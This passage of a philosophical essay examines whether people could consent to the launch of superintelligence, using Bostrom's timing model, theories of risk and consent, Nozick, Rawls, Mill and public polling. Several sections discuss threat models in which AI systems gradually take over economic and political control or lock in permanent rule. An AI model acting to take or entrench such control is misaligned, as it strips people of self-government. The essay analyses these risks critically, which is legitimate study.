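*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>).

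If life became twice as good, for example, the threshold would be 98.6%. The threshold depends far more on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years to the original 40 and life became no better, it would fall to 33%.

A threshold of 97% doesn't mean that launching at a 90% risk is wise, because waiting might make the launch safer. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate, *r*, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. In this model, if waiting is worthwhile at all, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

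(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. Below 18.6%, another year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points, and people would lose more by dying before the launch than they would gain from the lower risk.

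His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they can build such a system, then be ready to pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system.

### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom qualifies these results in several ways. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves those of future generations for later work. He also leaves out what he calls arcane matters, such as whether AI systems have moral status. He notes that nobody can simply set a launch date, and that trying to pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

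The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted for discussion on the forum LessWrong opens with a request not to fixate on the numbers. It is also slightly more cautious, calling it "plausible" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, whereas the version on his own website calls this "clear".

The surgery comparison also assumes there is no gentler treatment. Bostrom accepts that waiting much longer could be best if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. By his formula, if ordinary medicine raised life expectancy to 200 years and safety work still removed a tenth of the risk each year, the risk at which to launch would fall from 18.6% to about 3.9%. From a starting risk of 20%, people would wait nearly 16 years instead of eight months. So someone who thinks narrow AI tools could cure the main diseases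 of old age can accept all his mathematics and still want a long delay.

### The threshold differs between people

Forty years is an average, and people differ in how many years they have left. If a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with *L* years left gains only if the risk is below 20/(*L* + 20).

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if the launch succeeds | Launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
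|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 8 | 28 | 71% |

Suppose a student has 60 years left to live and her grandfather has 8. At a risk of 35%, launching would raise his life expectancy to 18.2 years and lower hers to 52. Their combined total would rise by 2.2 years, so a planner who looked only at the total would approve despite the student's loss. Larger promised benefits would reduce the conflict. If success meant 1,400 years for both of them, launching would raise her life expectancy at any risk below 95.7% and his at any risk below 99.4%, so they would hardly disagree.

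Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ in this way. He concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. He adds that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour launching sooner.

That may be true of their interests, but it is risky to infer what they would say. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, who were asked how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value staying alive, but it is also evidence that people who know a patient well can be wrong about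 which trade-offs the patient would accept. An AI company guessing on behalf of billions of strangers would probably do worse.

A man in a poor village may have few years left because nobody has treated his tuberculosis. He might accept a high risk from superintelligence if the alternative were to stay sick. But someone who could easily pay for ordinary antibiotics can't cite his willingness as a reason to risk his life.

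### The patient's signature

A surgeon ordinarily needs the patient's consent as well as favourable odds. Olle Häggström, who told the story of the reckless taxi driver, complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" in his paper, and thinks the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He repeats his call for informed consent and now proposes a minimum standard, the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

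The first part of the charge is literally correct, since the word "consent" does not appear in Bostrom's paper or its appendices. When he discusses who might choose to pause before deployment, he mentions company leaders and policymakers.

The charge of elitism is weaker. On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly criticised the surgery analogy for leaving out the patient's preferences and letting a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can still help her make it. In the case of AI, he said, one can study how different choices would affect people's interests without settling who ought to choose. He added that the process that decides the outcome probably won't be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the useful question may be how various people should try to influence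 it.

This is a fair defence of the calculation, since a doctor can work out the odds of an operation without performing it. But for the same reason, the calculation can't authorise a launch. The analogy makes this easy to forget because a heart patient decides only about her own heart. Launching superintelligence would be more like a surgeon operating on everyone in a hospital at once, including the student with a minor complaint, because the only operation available treats either all of them or none. Some patients would have excellent reasons to want it, but the others would still need a better justification than the average survival figures.

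### Other things people care about

Someone may also refuse the gamble for reasons unrelated to how long she will live. Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for children. It favours waiting, but he suggests in his paper that concern for elderly parents, which favours hurrying, might roughly cancel it out. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and noted that most people already don't understand most technology.

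Häggström doubts that most people's preferences resemble those in the calculation. He suggests that if you asked an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, she would probably think the question was crazy rather than name even 1%. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, but we can work out what it would imply. If a person values the life she would gain *V* times as much as the life she has left, and cares about nothing else, she should accept any risk below 1 − 1/*V*. She should then accept up to 50% if she thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, but only up to about 9% if she thinks it would be 10% better.

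Bostrom recognises that extra years may be worth less to people the more they already have. He notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he adjusts for this using values from health economics, the best waiting times increase, but not dramatically. In one version, with a starting risk of 50% and a tenth of the risk removed each year, the wait grows from 6.7 years to 8.4.

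No adjustment of this kind covers the person who refuses even a 1% risk. She may love the idea of living for centuries and still think that everyone's death would be far worse than her own, or that it isn't something to trade for a longer life. An advocate of launching could say that she is confused about what she wants. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he won't accept imposing a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people longer lives.

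### People who are left out

The calculation also omits everyone who would have lived later. Häggström finds this striking because much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He suspects that the restriction lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as merely the result of one perspective. Bostrom said on LessWrong that he wasn't defending that perspective as correct, but thought its implications were worth working out because it might form part of a more plausible view.

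Another commenter there objected that earlier generations who reasoned in this way would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to living people in other countries. The commenter pointed to policies on climate change and nuclear waste, which look many decades ahead or further. Both have a point about politics. But a person can reject the gamble without giving future people equal weight, as long as she thinks human extinction is worse than the deaths of the people it would kill.

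A footnote in Bostrom's paper mentions that one could treat the risk as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader pointed out that the simplest model would then also favour a scheme that killed 97% of people for certain and gave the remaining 3% 1,400 years each, since the average would be 42 years instead of 40. The scheme is monstrous, yet it seems better than a 97% chance of killing everybody if anyone cares at all about future generations, because the survivors could have children.

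Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to say it makes a 97% risk acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences were the same by every measure. That view is reasonable, but it implies that life expectancy can't settle what some people may do to others, which is the question consent is supposed to answer.

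### When people can be asked

Hypothetical consent is most useful when people can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient in an emergency room. Most of the people whom superintelligence would endanger can be asked. If a company believes they would agree, it can explain its reasons and ask them. Their actual answer would then replace the company's prediction, and a refusal would show that the prediction was wrong.

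The company doesn't have permission from people who refused, even if they would have agreed had they understood more. Some of them might have, which is a good reason to explain the project better and ask again. The grandfather with eight years left may have strong reasons to accept a launch, and if Bostrom's assumptions are right, so may nearly everyone alive. But having good reason to authorise a company isn't the same as authorising it, as Simmons argued about states.

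It is still sometimes acceptable to act first and ask later. In an example Enoch adapts from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. A bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back until an interpreter arrives. The bystander can defend this by saying that the man would have agreed if he had known the bridge was unsafe. The defence is convincing partly because the man loses only a few minutes and can still cross once he has heard the warning. A developer who launched a superintelligence on the same grounds could not give people their choice back if it turned out they would have refused.

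## Does agreeing to a gamble, or to each step, make the outcome legitimate?

If the man at the unsafe bridge hears the interpreter's warning and crosses anyway, he has chosen to gamble. Even if everyone had likewise given valid consent at the start of the AI transition, it would be unclear how far their consent extended to what followed.

In a 1981 essay on equality, Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how other risks turn out. Someone who loses money by investing in an AI company has bad option luck, while someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Dworkin thought justice doesn't require us to even out the results of option luck. He also thought insurance could turn brute luck into option luck, because someone who could have insured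 himself against blindness and decided not to has taken a gamble. Extinction caused by AI would be bad brute luck for Idris, the fisherman, because he can't decline the risk and can't insure against it, since no insurer would be left to pay.

The law has an old rule that no wrong is done to the willing. In 1929, New York's highest court applied it to James Murphy, who had broken his kneecap at Coney Island on The Flopper, a moving belt that made people fall over. Other visitors were falling on it when he decided to join them. Judge Benjamin Cardozo overturned the verdict Murphy had won, writing that "the timorous may stay at home". But Cardozo added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been obscure, or so serious that visitors could assume somebody had taken precautions. Many of the dangers of advanced AI are both obscure and that serious, and people can't avoid them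 by declining to take part.

### Consent to a risk and consent to a harm

If a patient accepts a 1% risk of nerve damage and a careful surgeon damages the nerve by accident, he hasn't wronged her. But she hasn't given him permission to cut it on purpose, or to operate drunk, which would raise the risk above the 1% she accepted.

A woman who takes a short cut through a park at night, knowing that robbers work there, also accepts a risk. If one robs her, he still wrongs her, because he chose to do it and her decision to walk through the park did not give him permission.

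This matters for the AI transition because some of its dangers are accidents and others are things people might do. Suppose everyone had accepted a 1% chance that careful developers would lose control of a system. If that happened, the victims would be in much the same position as the patient. Now suppose they had also been told of a 10% chance that the head of a company would use the system to seize power. Their decision to go ahead anyway would not have given him permission to do so.

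Even people who gamble recklessly keep some claims on others. In 1999, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that theories like Dworkin's seem to let paramedics leave an uninsured driver to die at the roadside if he caused the crash. Most of us think they must help him, although he could have driven more carefully and bought insurance.

### A draw for all the land

Suppose ten people jointly own the only farmland on an island, which comes to 300 acres. They could take 30 acres each and all live comfortably. Instead, they unanimously agree to a fair draw in which one of them will get everything. Each person's expected share is still

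0.1 × 300 = 30 acres.

Vera wins. Anton and the other eight losers must now work for her or go hungry.

Anton can't reasonably complain that Vera has more land than he does, since he wanted the draw and would have kept everything if he had won. If ten people with steady jobs had drawn lots for $300 in cash, there would be little more to say. But this draw also gave Vera the power to tell the other nine people what to do, which nobody had before. Anton staked his independence as well as his land, and he had a 90% chance of losing both.

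He could have gambled without staking his independence. Suppose the winner got 210 acres and each loser kept 10. The expected share would be the same:

0.1 × 210 + 0.9 × 10 = 30 acres.

If 10 acres can feed a person, Anton can turn down Vera's offers of work. She is still 21 times richer than he is, but he doesn't need her goodwill to eat. Similarly, people could agree to let the winner of an AI race become enormously rich without agreeing to depend on it for food, safety or the right to vote.

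Anton's agreement to the original draw plausibly lets Vera farm the land and keep the harvest. It doesn't let her demand that he marry her son in return for bread, because his obedience was never part of the stake. If the prize were a season of Anton's labour, he might well owe it to her, just as someone who loses a bet about the washing-up has to wash up. But even if the ten had explicitly agreed that the winner would also rule the others, it is much harder to believe that one afternoon's draw could make him her subject for forty years, during which he might come to regret it and she might become cruel. Anton's daughter, born five years later, never agreed to the draw, so even if his agreement binds him, it gives Vera no right to rule her.

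### Judging a risk by people's prospects

The ten islanders agreed to their draw, but most risks fall on people whom nobody has asked. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a way of justifying such risks to each person who bears them. He uses a version of Scanlon's test, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) judges a policy *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows how it will turn out.

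In one of Frick's cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one kind. The first vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If a 0.1% risk of death is worth taking to avoid the limp, the second vaccine offers every child better prospects. He therefore thinks we can justify it to each of them, even though about a thousand will probably die. If doctors knew from the start which thousand children it would fail to protect, those children could reject it, because they would be certain to die.

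Critics who judge the policy *ex post*, by how things turn out for people, object that somebody is certain to lose in the first case too. If the children's risks are independent, the chance that none of them dies is

0.999<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−1,000</sup>,

which is practically zero. We don't know the victims' names, but we know that there will be victims, and that each will have lost her life so that others could avoid a limp. Suppose a sealed file in the health ministry already listed them. On Frick's view, the ministry could use the second vaccine as long as nobody opened the file, although opening it would not change what happened to a single child. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has implications that most of its natural supporters would find very hard to accept, and that they should adopt an ex post approach instead.

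The ex post view has a problem too. It seems to require a ban on holiday flights, because aeroplanes occasionally crash onto people on the ground, and someone killed this way has a stronger complaint than a tourist who has to take the train. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as worth taking seriously, but acknowledges that it seems to forbid many valuable activities that most people think are permissible. A third view, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount a person's complaint only if her fate is objectively a matter of chance, not merely unknown to us. That would explain why the sealed file seems to matter. The children listed in it were doomed from the beginning, so the 0.1% risk describes only what the ministry knows.

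The dispute matters more for some dangers of AI than for others. If a million workers each face a 5% chance of losing their livelihoods, about 50,000 will probably lose them, and the ex post critic objects on their behalf. A risk of extinction is different because there may be no victims at all. If one machine independently gives each of eight billion people a 2% chance of dying, and another has a 2% chance of killing everyone, each person's prospects are the same with either machine, so the two are equally bad on the ex ante view. On a simple ex post view, the first is worse, since it is almost certain to kill about 160 million people, whereas the second will probably kill nobody. Yet many people would think the second worse, because it might leave no survivors and no later generations. Neither view accounts for this, because both consider only the complaints of individuals.

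The ex ante view also gives no weight to anyone's refusal. The student and her grandfather from the previous section faced a launch with a 35% risk of killing everyone. It would lower her life expectancy by 8 years and raise his by 10.2. If the stronger claim is the one with more expected years at stake, his claim wins, and the launch is justified to her even though she rejects it. Frick could give her claim extra weight because the launch would endanger her, whereas nobody caused her grandfather's old age. Even then, under this view, neither person's consent would affect whether the launch was justified.

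Frick adds a restriction for plans with several stages. Suppose a disease threatens everyone, and doctors could cure it by drawing lots and performing a fatal experiment on the loser. Before the draw, the plan would improve everyone's chances. But after the draw, the doctors would have to justify the experiment to a particular person who is certain to die from it, and Frick thinks they couldn't. By the same reasoning, even if a draw was fair, Vera must still be able to justify to Anton what she does afterwards.

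Victims of a justified risk may also be owed compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why people harmed by risky but useful practices should receive it. If a policy was justified to someone by her prospects, it's unclear why her bad luck should give her a new claim. An AI company that relied on Frick's view could tell a translator that she has no complaint because she had a fair chance of benefiting. She could reply that the practice was acceptable only because people shared its benefits, so the company should now share the fortune it made.

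### Nozick's just steps

The islanders chose the rules of their draw and knew every possible result. But people often reach an outcome through millions of separate choices, without anyone agreeing to it as a whole. Robert Nozick thought such an outcome could still be just. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he wrote that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just".

Nozick asks readers to imagine any distribution of wealth they think is fair. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. A million people come to watch him that season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The spectators knew where their money was going and would rather see him play than keep it. People who had no dealings with him still have their fair shares. Nozick concludes that nobody has a complaint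 of injustice, and that a government could keep the original distribution only by constantly interfering in what people freely do with their money.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that the spectators might not have thought about the power their combined quarters would give Chamberlain. The transactions also affect people who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born, who will grow up in a less equal society. A spectator is free to give away her quarter, but doing so doesn't show that she has agreed to the society that results when a million people do the same.

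Rawls makes a more general objection in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977). Agreements are fair only if the conditions in which people make them are fair, and many separate agreements can gradually destroy those conditions even if nobody cheats. If a landowner's family buys farms from willing sellers for a century, the last few farmers may have nobody else to sell to, even though no single purchase was wrong. Rawls doesn't blame the family, since no single buyer or seller could have foreseen where the sales were leading. He thinks public institutions must keep correcting these conditions, for example by taxing inheritance, so that people are otherwise free to make their own bargains without worrying about their combined effect.

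Nozick's theory also limits what owners may do. He says nobody may appropriate the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and the same applies to someone whose waterhole becomes the only one because the others have dried up. So even on Nozick's view, Vera couldn't use her land to starve the other islanders. But if she paid them slightly more than they would have earned if nobody owned the land, he would have little objection to her deciding everything else.

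### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how humanity might lose control through steps like these, without any AI system staging a coup. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose the wages that let them influence what the economy produces.

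CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the start of the process with an imaginary company, Hammer Co., whose owner learns that robots can make hammers faster than her workers. To continue the story, suppose she buys some. The next year, she lets software run the accounts and choose suppliers because it does both better than her managers. Her customers like the cheaper hammers. Eventually she notices that the company loses money whenever she overrules the software, so she stops. She chose each step freely but never decided to hand over the company.

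Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make such choices hard to avoid, because firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind. A made-up example shows how this can leave everyone worse off. Suppose there are 50 firms, and each owner can gain 10 by handing control to AI. Each handover also makes every owner lose 0.5, because people have a little less influence over the economy. An owner who hands over alone gains 9.5 overall. If all 50 do it, each gains 10 but loses 25, and ends up 15 worse off. But an owner who holds out while the other 49 hand over loses 24.5, so she has a reason to join them.

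In this example, each owner agrees to her own handover but not to the other 49, which leave her 24.5 worse off without anyone asking her. Nozick would probably treat that loss as he treats a business lost to a more efficient rival, which doesn't violate anybody's rights. Rawls could accept that no individual owner acted wrongly and still say that the outcome is unjust, because the conditions for fair bargaining have disappeared.

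How far they disagree depends on how badly people fare. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while AI systems make most of the decisions and direct a growing share of resources. If every step was voluntary, Nozick's theory gives little reason to object. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Their situation begins to resemble a desert with one waterhole, where Nozick's own limit would apply.

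The prediction may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, including Kulveit's, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People might also notice the pattern and stop. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that stopping would be simple, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them.

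Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, describes a similar future in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views, not necessarily the company's. He imagines a company that can do almost everything without human labour, and whose human managers only slow it down. If this happened throughout the economy, competition would drive people to give up control of the economy. Ball warns that we might arrive at an outcome we don't want "even if we made wise decisions at every step along the way".

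The title refers to a belief Ball finds common in the AI industry, that machines will inevitably replace humans as the ones in charge. When he gave the essay as a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he explained that this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory, who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said it wasn't his preferred outcome but that nobody could now stop superintelligence. People who think this don't believe the matter depends on their choice, so the silent consensus fails Hume's condition for consent even inside the industry.

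Ball rejects both the outcome and the idea that it is inevitable. He told his audience that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause much more unemployment than it has. But he acknowledged that he might be wrong, and that if autonomous companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* in The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, the measures he discussed included restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine objected that this could give a few technology companies a monopoly. Nozick would recognise the problem, because keeping the background fair requires someone with the power to interfere, and that power may itself become a threat. Rawls could reply that leaving the background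 alone also lets power build up, with fewer ways to hold anyone to account.

### Mill on selling oneself

People might still agree to the outcome if they knew where the steps were leading. In a *New York Times* column about handing AI control of the world, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China far more powerful than every other country. In return, Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work, but they could never recover the control they had given up. He thinks AI visionaries imagine a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

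John Stuart Mill considered a similar bargain for one person. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society should generally let a man do as he likes with his own life, but that the law should not enforce a contract in which he sells himself as a slave. Mill's reason was that we respect the man's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice would end it. He wrote that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". Nozick disagreed and thought a free system would let a man sell himself.

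Mill's argument is compatible with letting people make some irrevocable choices. A woman who gives her brother a kidney can't take it back, and nobody thinks surgeons should refuse her for that reason. She keeps the right to make every later decision about her life, whereas someone who sells himself into slavery gives up that right. Pressing Klein's button is more like selling oneself than like giving away a kidney, because people would be handing over control of decisions they haven't yet faced.

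Mill had given another reason in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). We usually let people judge their own interests because they know their lives better than a government does. He thought this justification was much weaker when someone committed to something before experiencing it and could not back out even after experience had shown it to be a mistake. No one has lived under a superintelligence. A person might reasonably try it for a year if she could leave at the end, but agreeing to it forever would mean trusting her present guess over anything she later learned.

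People might still accept a permanent ruler to escape something worse. If the only alternative were certain extinction, refusing on principle would not protect anyone's freedom. The laboratory employee whom Teslo met similarly feared extinction more than disempowerment, but he was comparing two results of building superintelligence. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every plan he knows of for superintelligence either hands control to AI systems or looks at least as bad, and that the only alternative is not to build it. If he is right, a company that asks people to accept superintelligence is in effect asking them to accept the handover, and it should tell them so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would reject that description of his aims. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people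 to surrender their free will to AI.

Governments have always had to keep winning people's cooperation, so they have never needed a contract like the slave's. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball warns that machines could replace the soldiers, officials and taxpayers that governments have relied on. An agreement meant to be temporary could then become permanent without anyone changing its terms.

### Can one generation bind the next?

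A man couldn't sell his grandchildren even if he could sell himself. Locke wrote that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, although he can attach conditions to the land he leaves them. Yet parents do bind their children to some extent, because children grow up under laws and debts they had no part in making.

Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should have a time limit. Writing to James Madison from Paris in September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from tables of life expectancy that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that a constitution or law that lasted any longer would rule by force and not by right. He rejected the reply that each generation could repeal what it disliked, because assemblies are hard to gather and private interests get in the way.

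Madison replied the following February that some debts pay for things that mainly benefit later people, such as repelling an invader, so it's fair for those people to help repay them. He also argued that if every law expired on a fixed date, property would lose its value as the date approached and people would fight over what came next. He thought a society had to presume that people accept the laws they leave in place.

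Madison is surely right about roads, war debts and most constitutions, but his presumption of acceptance makes sense only if people could change the laws. A "lock-in" is an arrangement that later people can't change, however many of them want to. A company or government with a superintelligence might be able to create one, for instance by having the system enforce today's rules forever. The silence of people living under those rules would not be evidence that they accepted them.

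Every generation makes some permanent decisions. People who wiped out the dodo took it from everyone who came later, and a parliament that abolishes slavery hopes nobody will ever bring it back. The unborn weren't consulted about abolition, but we don't think that makes it illegitimate. Abolition also leaves later people free to govern themselves, which a permanent AI ruler would not. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to defend than a launch that can't be undone, because later generations could repeal the ban if they learned to build such systems safely. That defence would fail if the people who imposed the ban used machines to enforce it on all later generations.

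Anton's daughter might grow up to find that Vera farms the island well and treats everyone kindly. The daughter might even choose the same arrangement if somebody asked her. To find out whether she would, Vera has to offer her land of her own, or some other way to live without Vera's permission, and be prepared for her to take it.

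## Could a public decision do the work of consent?

Vera can ask Anton's daughter in person, but a country usually has to hold a vote to get an answer from millions of people. On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Just over half voted no, and the plant never opened. If about 15,000 voters had switched sides, it would have opened, and almost half the voters would have had to live with a risk they had just rejected.

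A vote binds even the people who lost, whereas a patient's consent binds only the patient, so a vote's authority must come from something other than consent. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that it comes from equality. People who share a society disagree about how to run it and need some way to decide. If everyone has an equal say, nobody can complain that the procedure ranks her judgement below her neighbour's, but someone who ignores the result puts her own judgement above everybody else's. On this view, an Austrian engineer who had voted to start the reactor had no right to start it after losing the vote, even though he had never agreed to leave it off.

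Losing is also easier to accept when it isn't final. Americans banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, after its opponents had spent years persuading people. Austrians could have voted again and opened Zwentendorf. But people who lost a vote on launching a superintelligence might never get another, so a vote to launch needs more authority than a vote to wait. Waiting also does permanent harm to patients who die before a cure arrives, but the people still alive can change course.

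### May a majority endanger a minority?

Voters and their representatives regularly impose deadly risks. American states have repeatedly raised their speed limits, and in 2019 Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that the increases had caused nearly 37,000 deaths over 25 years. Some of the dead had surely opposed the higher limits. Yet few people would say the states had no right to set them. The added risk to each person was small, most people who bore it also used the roads, and any state could lower its limit again.

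Democracies sometimes impose much larger risks. They have conscripted men who voted against a war and sent them to fight in it. The usual defence is that the country faces a danger that no one can avert alone. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1905 to uphold a $5 fine on Henning Jacobson, a pastor who had refused vaccination during a smallpox outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It held that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. But it also suggested that the law should spare an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous, and Jacobson was only fined, not vaccinated by force.

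Someone who accepts Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient might see ageing as the epidemic and superintelligence as the vaccine. But Jacobson could have infected his neighbours, whereas Idris, the fisherman, endangers no one by declining to take part in the gamble. Jacobson could also refuse the vaccine and pay a $5 fine, but Idris couldn't pay to be left out of a launch.

Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority if it strips some citizens of their votes or basic liberties, because it then attacks the equality that its authority depends on. This would rule out placing all the danger in one unpopular district. It may not rule out a gamble with everyone's life, including the majority's own, because the majority wouldn't be treating anyone as inferior. But Idris objects to the danger itself, which is fairer when everyone shares it equally but no smaller. A simple majority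 seems enough for risks that are small or that later voters can end. If a decision carries a serious chance of killing everyone, it would be reasonable to require a far larger majority and strong evidence that waiting would be worse.

### Voters in other countries

A national majority has even less authority over foreigners. In 2000, the Czech Republic started up a nuclear power station at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from Austria. Austrians blocked border crossings in protest, but they had no vote in Czech elections, and their own 1978 referendum on nuclear power did not bind the Czech government.

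The United States did something much worse in March 1954, when it exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Americans had elected the government that ordered the test, but the islanders could not vote for it. They petitioned the United Nations to end the tests, but the United States kept testing in the islands until 1958.

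International law might protect people whom another country's voters can't represent. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against irreversible harm, though they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute that principle's exact content. Even if they are right, a government could meet this duty by regulating its AI companies strictly, without consulting the people in other countries who are exposed to the risk.

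Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer turned from consent to political legitimacy as the standard for climate experiments, and wanted a global institution accountable to states. No such institution governs AI, so a vote in one country could at most settle what that country's citizens may demand of each other.

### What people say when asked

No country has put superintelligence to a referendum, so polls are the closest thing to a public answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute is a think tank that campaigns to keep AI under human control. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. It gave examples,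 such as designing better AI systems, and mentioned both the enormous benefits supporters expect and the extreme risks critics fear.

Among these respondents, 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted companies to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The institute classed most of the remaining answers as ambiguous. Yet 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build such systems, while 66% considered the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to.

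The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, drew a stronger conclusion than these answers support. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% are everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", including people who weren't sure and the roughly 11% who would let companies proceed in the normal way. A fairer summary is that four times as many people wanted to stop or wait as wanted to go ahead.

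Other polls ask about AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In it, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace and 2% said too slowly, while 49% said they used chatbots. Since 63% and 49% add up to 112%, at least 12% of adults must both use chatbots and think AI is advancing too quickly. This is more evidence against inferring consent from use. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in autumn 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

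Polls that ask about a ban get different answers. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently; 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down, according to *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most favoured measures for safe deployment over a ban or leaving companies alone.

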